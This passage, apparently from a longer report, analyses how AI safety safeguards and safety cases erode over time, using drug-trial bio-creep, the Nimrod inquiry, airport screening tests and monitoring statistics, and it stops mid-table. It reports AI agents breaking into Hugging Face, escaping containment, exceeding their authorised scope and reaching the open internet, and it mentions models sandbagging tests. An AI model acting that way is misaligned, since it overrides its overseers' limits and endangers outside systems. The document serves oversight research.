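The AI research threshold shows how much can depend on wording. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's August Risk Report puts the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. On 1 September, the system card for Mythos 5.1 still described that model's effect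 on Anthropic's research as "in line with current trends".

On 5 November, METR published a broader analysis. It found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR believed that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration.

Four days later, the system card for Mythos 5.2 concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had determined the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company is heading.

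thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagrees with the judgement about the model. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three times. That estimate was for a later internal model, but thezvi considers the two close in ability.

The filing is still evidence that companies don't always demand less proof over time. Anthropic could have waited until it observed a clear doubling, but benchmarks show acceleration only after the research has happened. Acting on a forecast is stricter here because the company becomes more cautious on weaker evidence of danger, though using an equally uncertain forecast to rule out a danger would be looser.

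Outsiders can't check the forecast because Anthropic redacted predictions about future models. It is also unclear what the determination requires, and Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications. Some of the policy's duties, such as certain outside reviews, apply when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has not.

### Bio-creep, or judging each release against the last

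Medical researchers have studied what happens when people approve each new drug by comparing it with the previous one. If an effective treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers may instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than the current one. The new drug might then become the comparison for the next trial. If every drug is slightly worse than the last, one that is no better than a placebo could eventually pass, a problem known as bio-creep.

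If each step loses a share *δ* of the remaining benefit, the share left after *n* steps is

(1 − *δ*)^*n*.

If each of ten successive drugs loses 5 per cent of the previous drug's effect, the tenth keeps 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, of the original's effect. If researchers instead compared every drug with the original and allowed a total loss of 5 per cent, they would reject the second drug, which has already lost 9.75 per cent.

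A sound trial makes the worst case unlikely. Under the usual statistical standard, a drug that is exactly 5 per cent worse has only a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, so ten such drugs in a row would almost never pass. But a drug that is only slightly worse passes more easily in a large trial, and ten successive losses of 2.5 per cent would leave only 78 per cent of the original benefit. New drugs can also be better than the old ones, which would stop or reverse the decline.

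Everson-Stewart and Emerson tested this with simulations in 2010 and found that bio-creep was rare unless the comparison drug's effect had changed between trials. In later simulations, Odem-Davis and Fleming found that the risk of bio-creep could be high even without such changes, when a new drug has to keep most of the old one's benefit, as with antibiotics for meningitis.

AI safeguards are a harder case because models become more capable and attackers learn new methods, so a safeguard may protect less well than it did a year ago. Companies may also use a weaker test than drug researchers do. Suppose an old filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and a new one catches 90 per cent. If a company tests each on 200 requests and looks only for a statistically significant difference, it will miss the decline slightly more than half the time. With a non-inferiority test that has a limit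 of 5 percentage points, the company would wrongly approve the new filter only 2.5 per cent of the time.

The biology filter on Claude Fable could be an example of a long chain. Help Net Security reports that biology blocks fell by about 40 per cent from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. Fable 5's August update had already cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. If Fable 5.1 used the updated filter and the two figures are comparable, the block rate has fallen to about 9 per cent of its launch level. Finding that each filter is about as robust as the last would not show how robust the latest filter is compared with June's.

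Thezvi makes a similar complaint about the tests for biological weapons. Graders estimated that the reports expert teams wrote with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without a model, compared with 8.4 days for those written with Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but asks what result would have shown that it had.

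Comparing each model with a fixed reference would help reveal growing danger as well as shrinking protection. If each model can cause 10 per cent more harm than the last, each increase can look normal, yet after ten releases the potential harm is 2.6 times as large.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI provides some of the best evidence that a release test can still make a difference. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its policy. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

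OpenAI had never given a model this rating before, and the rating required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A company that only wanted to release quickly would have had good reason to keep Astra in the category below.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after its Critical rating, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. In November, it released another model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI planned to give all approved members of its security programme access within weeks. So a Critical rating doesn't necessarily prevent a model's release, but it determines which safeguards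 the model needs and who can use it.

OpenAI's decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is stronger evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had shelved a release planned for October after internal safety tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and added that the company's new evidence requirements slow the pace of releases. By contrast, OpenAI had released the flattering ChatGPT update despite its expert testers' doubts.

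Both Astra decisions came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The timing fits the theory that companies tighten their controls after highly visible failures, but it doesn't show whether they will keep those controls tight after a long period without such failures.

The next version of OpenAI's policy could show more clearly whether the standard for release has weakened. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the policy because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI could apply the new rules to the test results that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra and publish the outcome. If the model would now pass, the standard has loosened.

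## Do safety cases prevent the decline or conceal it?

A safety case records, before release, why a company thinks its system is safe, which makes it easier to tell later whether the company has lowered its standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the safety case to a given context, but that context can change after people sign the document. Anyone who checks the case again can see which of its assumptions no longer hold. Without that check, people may still be reassured by a case written for a system that has since changed.

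### What a safety case contains

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. It should also list the assumptions the argument depends on. The table shows an invented safety case for a misuse filter.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter misses under 1 per cent of harmful biology requests |
| Evidence | It blocked all 300 harmful requests in a test |
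| Argument | A filter that missed 1 per cent or more would probably have missed at least one of the 300 |
| Assumptions | The test requests resemble those attackers send; nobody used them to build the filter; the filter and model in use are the ones tested |

By the rule of three, the test supports the claim with about 95 per cent confidence, as long as the assumptions hold.

A case for a whole AI model would combine many claims like this one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could use: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent one, the model is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or credible AI advisers consider it safe. An inability argument stops holding when a new model gains the dangerous ability, and a control argument stops holding when the model or an attacker learns to get past the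 controls.

In older high-hazard industries, the company running a plant or railway usually writes the safety case and a regulator decides whether to accept it. AI companies mostly do both jobs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. Whoever accepts the case therefore also decides how much risk is acceptable, including for people outside the company.

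### True evidence for a false claim

Suppose the team in the example wants fewer false positives and uses the 300 test requests to decide how far to raise the threshold. If it changes nothing else and stops before any of the 300 gets through, the claim still holds. In about 95 per cent of random samples of 300 harmful requests, fewer than 1 per cent of all harmful requests will score below the lowest score in the sample, so a threshold set at that score is still strict enough.

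Retraining the filter is riskier because it can fit the filter to the test in many more ways. Suppose a retrained version misses 4 per cent of harmful requests, including 12 of the 300 in the test. The engineers train it on those 12 until it blocks them all. If this also fixes half of its other misses, the true miss rate is now 2 per cent, twice what the safety case claims. The test record still shows 300 requests and no misses. A filter with a 2 per cent miss rate would block all of 300 fresh requests only about once in 430 tests.

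Replacing the model can have a similar effect if the filter scores the model's answers. In the bell-curve model, suppose the scores of harmful answers centre on 4 and the filter blocks anything above 1.6, so it misses 0.8 per cent of them. If a new model words its answers differently and the scores of its harmful answers centre on 3.5, the same filter misses 2.9 per cent.

OpenAI discovered a similar weakness in its tests in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model trained to work on long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. A safety case based on the old tests could have been wrong about the model even if it described the test results accurately.

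The users can change too. Suppose the filter misses 0.1 per cent of plainly harmful requests and 3 per cent of disguised ones. If one harmful request in ten is disguised, it misses about 0.4 per cent of all harmful requests. If half are disguised, it misses about 1.6 per cent, even though the filter, the model and the safety case have not changed.

In each of these examples, the evidence in the document remains true, so nobody has an obvious reason to correct it. The assumptions failed, and people are less likely to check an assumption than a test result.

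### The Nimrod's paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, explained that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The inquiry's 2009 report, also titled *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

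According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems rushed the Nimrod safety case and cut corners. It left 40 per cent of the listed hazards "Open", meaning it had not finished dealing with them, and 30 per cent "Unclassified". If the two groups did not overlap, the company had settled fewer than a third of the hazards.

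The inquiry found that people accepted such a document mainly because they widely believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. So they treated the safety case as paperwork, when it should have tested whether the flying record justified their confidence. The inquiry also found that BAE Systems had given the impression at handover that the job was complete, without disclosing how many hazards remained open, and that the ministry's team had not read the reports carefully before signing off.

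This safety case concealed danger, but it isn't clear evidence of erosion, because it was poor from the start. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that the armed forces had only introduced safety cases in 2002. This disaster and the other famous ones also can't show how common such safety cases are. The inquiry described the safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and didn't conclude that the idea was useless.

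Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "Risk Cases", a name meant to make people start from what could go wrong. According to Risktec, he proposed that they be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". A short document is harder to sign without reading, and one written by the people who run the system is more likely to reflect how they use it. But these principles are about writing and reading the case, and would not by themselves make anyone reopen it after a change. Haddon-Cave (2009, *Nimrod Review*) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness.

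### Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Nancy Leveson (2016) points out that approaches to certification differ greatly in the evidence they require. She thinks the problem with safety cases goes deeper than careless work. Her best-known objection is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion you have already reached. Engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is, and interpret ambiguous results in its favour. She would rather ask them to look for ways it could be dangerous.

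In the filter example, this bias could affect which 300 requests the team chooses. Even without meaning to cheat, a team that expects the filter to work may pick requests that look like typical attacks and leave out strange ones as unrealistic. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out that Leveson's criticisms are similar to the main problems Haddon-Cave found.

The bias may also spread to the people who read the case. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging them. Peter Ladkin, another safety researcher, asked why the same bias doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation, which mostly doesn't use safety cases. Boeing's part in certifying its own 737 MAX has since made civil aviation a weaker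 counterexample.

*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the same mailing list, offers a better reply. It reports that some companies present the same argument for the same equipment to aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and that assessors in the two systems work in much the same way. If so, the format may matter less than who does the checking. But this is one engineer's experience, and both systems could be biased. The post also gives an example of regulation creating bias. An international standard lets developers reuse old software as "proven in use", with weak requirements for showing that it is reliable, which resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

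Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases, but reject the claim that people only ever write them at the end of development. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic about the bias, and says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of it.

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and do little to make the system safe, and cites the Nimrod as an example. The warning is fair, although Haddon-Cave's remedy was to improve the safety case method.

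### Writing down the reasons to doubt

Safety engineers have tried to meet Leveson's objection by putting the counter-arguments into the case. A defeater is a recorded reason why part of the argument might be wrong. It can attack the claim, the evidence, or the step between them. For the filter, three defeaters might be:

- An outside tester got a harmful request past the filter.
- Some of the 300 "harmful" requests were actually harmless.
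- The engineers retrained the filter on the 300 requests, so blocking them proves little.

The last of these would have exposed the failure in the worked example, which the test result alone did not show. The team could answer this defeater with records showing that nobody had used the test requests in training. If the records later showed that somebody had, both the answer and the claim it protected would fail.

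Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes this search for defeaters central. The people preparing a case have to look for reasons it might fail, then answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt. They should accept the case only if the remaining doubts are too small to change the decision. This is closer to what Leveson wants, but the same team could still list objections that are easy to answer, and the case will omit any defeater nobody thinks of.

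A dynamic safety case is also meant to catch changes after approval. Each important assumption has a live indicator with a limit, and a reading beyond the limit requires someone to review the claim. For the filter, the indicators could include the version in use and the share of attacks that are disguised. Researchers studying how runway operators gradually loosen their automated controls take this approach, and others have proposed it for frontier AI.

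This should help with the failures in the worked example, since a new model would automatically put the claim in doubt. But if an indicator keeps raising alarms, the team may relax its limit or rewrite the assumption to match the current system. Because a dynamic case is easy to update, it can stay up to date while the standard it describes gets weaker. Keeping the old limits in the document, with the reason for each change, would at least let a later reader notice the weakening.

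### How much do safety cases help?

There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues note that people have claimed many benefits for them, but that researchers haven't established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost. Safety cases therefore share this lack of evidence with most other safety activities, but a company that adopts them is still relying more on a plausible theory than on measured results.

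Good evidence on this question would be hard to collect. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, for example, but it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator. A fall in accidents would not show which change had helped. Companies that write good safety cases may also have been careful already.

Some researchers propose calculating how much confidence a reader should have in a safety case by giving each piece of the argument a probability or score and combining them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of the techniques usually present an example where the answer looks plausible, instead of testing them in an experiment or against historical cases.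 *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the difficulty of capturing uncertainty among the main criticisms of safety cases, along with confirmation bias and a lack of guidance on how to build a good argument.

Even without a reliable formula, simple arithmetic is a useful warning. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have worked out what a safety case for an advanced model might need, including in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The idea is to train a model by having it debate, so that misleading arguments lose when an opponent exposes them. The sketch rests on four claims:

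1. The model has become good at debating.
2. Being good at debating means that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become significantly less honest while people are using it.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

If a reader is 90 per cent sure of each of the four claims, and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. If they aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent. Each part of a case can therefore look convincing while the conclusion is rather doubtful. The sketch doesn't assign such numbers, and it presents the unsolved research problems openly.

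The third claim addresses decline. In most of the earlier examples, the control was assumed to keep working, but here the developer has to demonstrate stability and maintain it through continued training. That makes the gap harder to overlook, though someone still has to show that the continued training works.

Anthropic also published safety case sketches in 2024 for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. Its developer would need evidence that the model is not hiding those abilities.

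### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would prefer a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI made the proposal after its agents had repeatedly got past the limits meant to contain them.

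*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes guidelines under which a safety case should cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone other than the case's main writers then looks for holes in it and assesses the risk independently in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist each review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the case is valid.

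The guidelines also include some functions of a dynamic safety case. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every relevant run when someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. Such a plan protects better against an outdated safety case than an annual review does, provided that staff report these problems and managers are willing to pause runs.

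The proposed guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they would not have required a new safety case when a company changed a filter on a released model. OpenAI has since described a safety review at each stage from research to public release, which could fill part of this gap.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that full implementation would be a large improvement but would still not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is the practice of listing risks and then dealing with each one, since the most serious danger may be missing from the list. That also happened with the Nimrod, whose safety case missed the key dangers. He would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well, so that they don't all belong to one level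 of management.

The vetoes may also be less independent than they look. In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). OpenAI said it did this so that safety staff could influence important decisions earlier. That is a real advantage, but a safety manager may find it harder to stop a run that their boss wants.

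Dissent also depends on staff feeling safe to disagree. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, but a dissent report would be worth much less if its writer feared the consequences.

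It is too early to know whether the proposal works. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI had restarted frontier training, with tighter security and no internet access, on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. Three weeks later, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Such findings should make OpenAI check whether its safety cases still hold.

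In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four specific claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. An assessor who can look for evidence against a claim addresses confirmation bias more directly than another document from the company would.

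OpenAI's leaders have also suggested similar rules for the whole industry. Under their proposal, reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of ability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this, and therefore who could reject an inadequate case.

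### If reviewers are judged by what they accept

Suppose teams submit 100 safety cases, of which 20 have a serious flaw, and reviewers never reject a sound case. A careful reviewer spends five days on each case, finds 16 of the flaws and accepts 84 cases. A hurried reviewer spends one day on each, finds only 6 and accepts 94. A manager who judges reviewers by acceptance rate or time to sign-off will think the hurried reviewer is doing better, even though they accepted 14 flawed cases instead of 4.

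A higher acceptance rate can also result from better work. If the teams improved their work so that only 10 cases were flawed, and the careful reviewer still found 80 per cent of the flaws, that reviewer would accept 92 cases. Only 2 of those would be flawed, compared with 14 of the 94 that the hurried reviewer accepts.

The teams would also adapt by learning which arguments reviewers accept quickly and reusing them, much as a model trained on approval learns what its raters like. The cases could become more persuasive without the systems they describe becoming safer.

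There is no public evidence that OpenAI judges its safety-case reviewers this way, but its staff have described similar pressure. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring new models during tests. By their account, the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously.

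The September guidelines would make the leaders of a training run accountable for its safety case and for their response to incidents, including in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This could give them a strong reason to find flaws before training starts. But if the company judges them mainly by how many cases they get approved and how few incidents they report, it could instead reward them for choosing easy claims and keeping quiet about problems.

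## How can lost margin be measured before an accident?

Incidents usually reveal lost protection too late to be much use. Suppose the imaginary filter's miss rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. It still receives 100 harmful cases every three months, and one miss in 100 still comes to light. The company should expect a visible incident every two and a half years instead of every five. It would have to count incidents for about 45 years to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

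Safety engineers call accident counts lagging indicators because the counts record harm that has already happened. The most direct leading indicator is the control's miss rate, which a company can estimate by testing the control on cases with known answers.

### Planting harmful cases

A seeded test is a known harmful case inserted into normal work to see whether the control catches it. The case must be unable to do harm if it gets through, so airports use fake bombs, and an AI company would have to withhold the model's answer.

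A company could instead recheck a random sample of what the control has passed, but this is slow when harm is rare. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work to find four cybersecurity evaluations in which a model had reached the open internet. If each incident had left a single transcript, a random sample would have needed about 254 million transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the four.

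Many airports test their screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener notices the threat and gives the screener feedback. The added images also make targets more common, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these images have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

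In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of the projected images. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of 600 images judged 34 per cent of them unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and some lay where no terrorist would put them. If the screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82 per cent of the realistic ones. A screener might also learn to look for badly projected images instead of weapons.

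Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overestimate how many real threats screeners would catch, but are useful for comparing screeners. Those who do well on projected images also tend to do well on a separate certification test. The images could be improved, especially those projected onto loose items in a tray. Of these, 65 per cent looked unrealistic, compared with 8 per cent of those projected onto bags.

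Airports also test screeners by sending people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), described a TSA programme in which local role players carried knives, guns and fake bombs. Some airports did suspiciously better than others on the same tests, so TSA paid a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and the first results suggested that the local tests had not stayed secret. After TSA told airport managers about this, the gap between local and contractor results seemed to narrow.

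It probably helps if testers don't work for the people they test. GAO's later testimony, *Aviation Security*, says TSA's Inspection office redesigned its covert tests in 2016, using statistical methods so that the findings might apply nationwide. According to Defense Daily, GAO judged those results sound but found that Security Operations, the office responsible for the local tests, could not ensure the quality of its own results. TSA was moving the local tests to the Inspection office.

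Testing can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Grover reported that TSA had switched off image projection on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because of a software problem. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 per cent of airports submitted no projection results, and headquarters had no process for checking which airports had reported.

A test can't help improve a control if the results don't reach the people who run it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that inspectors had tested American airport checkpoints and found serious weaknesses. They questioned whether the technology could detect threats hidden in footwear, now that a popular 2025 policy let passengers keep their shoes on. The Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA's leaders. Nearly five months after the final report, the inspectors had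 not received TSA's required response. By contrast, leaked test results had forced TSA to act in 2015.

Managers can test people who review online content or AI conversations in the same way, by adding a post with a known correct decision to their queue. Projection errors can't give the test away here, but a planted post could still stand out, for example because its account has no history. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command in a coding session was a seeded test of this kind.

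### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a control has an acceptable miss rate of *p*₀, and the company wants to know if it has risen to *p*₁. The approximate number of seeded cases it needs is

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent takes about 150 cases. With the same two error rates, a test based on incidents would require 45 years of data.

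Because misses come in whole numbers, the company can't hit both targets exactly. If it raises the alarm at 12 misses out of 150, it will detect the doubling 83 per cent of the time but have a 7 per cent risk of a false alarm. If it waits for 13, those figures fall to 75 and 4 per cent.

Smaller changes take many more test cases to detect. A rise from 5 to 6 per cent takes about 3,100 cases, and a rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent takes about 1,600. This makes erosion hard to detect, because it happens in small steps. As with bio-creep, the company should compare each result with the original miss rate as well as last month's.

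The number of test cases needed depends on what the company wants to learn. If 20 reviewers share 150 seeded cases, the company can measure the team's performance but learns little about any one reviewer. Measuring each reviewer as precisely as the team would take 3,000 cases. Fewer tests are enough to reveal a very high failure rate. ABC News reported in 2015 that airport screening had failed 67 of 70 tests, which was enough to show that screening was poor. But 70 tests would be too few to reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 5 to 10 per cent.

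### Adding up small signs

A company that plants a few cases every week can notice a rise sooner by combining the weekly results. A cumulative-sum chart does this with a running score:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *k*).

Here *x* is the number of misses this week, and *k* is an allowance between the number expected at the acceptable miss rate and the number expected at the rate the company wants to detect. With 50 seeded cases a week, a 5 per cent miss rate gives 2.5 misses on average, and a 10 per cent rate gives 5. The standard *k* for telling these two rates apart is (5 − 2.5)/ln 2, or about 3.6.

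The score rises in weeks with more than 3.6 misses and falls in weeks with fewer. It can't go below zero, so a long good period doesn't hide a later rise in misses. Suppose the company raises the alarm when the score reaches 5.

| Week | Misses | Calculation | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.4 + 5 − 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.8 + 6 − 3.6 | 4.2 |
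| 5 | 5 | 4.2 + 5 − 3.6 | 5.6 |

The chart raises the alarm in week five. A common alternative is to test each week separately and raise the alarm only if misses are more than three standard deviations above the expected number. That limit is 2.5 + 3 × 1.54, or about 7.1, so an alarm requires at least eight misses in a single week. The worst week here had six, so the weekly test never raises an alarm, although the control missed 23 of 250 cases, or 9.2 per cent.

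If the true miss rate doubles to 10 per cent, the cumulative chart takes an average of about four weeks to raise the alarm, and the weekly limit about eight. But the cumulative chart gives a false alarm about once every four years, compared with once every six for the weekly limit.

A team can easily disable such a chart by updating it too often. If the team recalculates *k* each quarter from its latest results, a slow rise in misses becomes part of the baseline and the score never builds up. Resetting the score to zero whenever somebody can explain a bad week has much the same effect.

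### Old tests and new ones

A frozen test set contains the same cases every time, so a change in the result must come from the control or from chance. But it doesn't include attackers' newer methods. A refreshed set adds them, though a higher miss rate might then only mean that the cases have become harder. Using both sets helps to distinguish a weaker control from harder cases.

| Misses on the frozen set | Misses on the refreshed set | Likely explanation |
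|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The filter has become weaker |
| Steady | Up | Attacks have improved, or the team has tuned the filter to the frozen set |
| Up | Steady | The filter has become weaker against old attacks, or the new cases are easier |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. To investigate, the company can keep a copy of the old filter and run it on the refreshed cases. If the old filter misses as many as the new one, attacks have probably improved. If the old filter does better, the new one has lost protection that the frozen set didn't reveal.

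Tuning can make a frozen test set unreliable even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a filter on the same 300 harmful cases and keeps the version with the fewest misses. If every version has a true miss rate of 5 per cent, each will miss about 15 cases on average. But if their errors are independent, the lowest count among the 20 will be only about eight. The team will report a miss rate of 2.7 per cent and believe it has nearly halved the misses, although the filter is no better.

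Similar versions of a filter tend to miss the same cases, which makes this effect smaller. But a team may use the same test set for years and try hundreds of versions. The best protection is to keep the frozen cases away from the people who tune the filter, let them run the test only occasionally, and tell them only whether the filter passed, not which cases got through.

Refreshing a test set takes extra work because someone has to keep finding new attacks. Anthropic already collects attacks on its biological weapons filters from its automated system and from hundreds of outside researchers who take part for rewards. A company could add such attacks to its test set, but the set also needs ordinary harmful requests, because successful attacks alone would exaggerate the filter's overall miss rate.

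### Indicators that could prove a safety case wrong

Seeded tests measure one control at a time. Makers of self-driving cars also use measurements with limits, like the indicators in a dynamic safety case. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the safety standard UL 4600 requires such measurements and calls them safety performance indicators. Passengers care how smoothly a car takes corners, but a measurement of that is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

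Koopman (2021) divides the claim that an automated car avoids pedestrians into three smaller claims: the car detects pedestrians, steers around those it detects, and stops if it can't steer around them. Each smaller claim can have its own indicator. For example, a company could count how often the software changes its classification of an object. Uber's software repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg before the car hit and killed her. If it had also done this with other pedestrians, the count could have exposed the weakness before anyone died.

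Collisions and injuries can be indicators too, but *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) classes them as lagging metrics. Other indicators test whether the safety case's assumptions are true and whether the system responds to faults as its designers expected. These tests take work to define, because a vague claim such as "the system is robust" can't be measured. A company can also game the indicators by choosing thresholds it knows it will never cross.

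AI developers could use similar indicators for the controls on their own models and staff. The table shows four, several of which Carlucci and colleagues propose.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number and age of exemptions | Temporary exceptions that have become permanent | One broad exemption replaces ten narrow ones |
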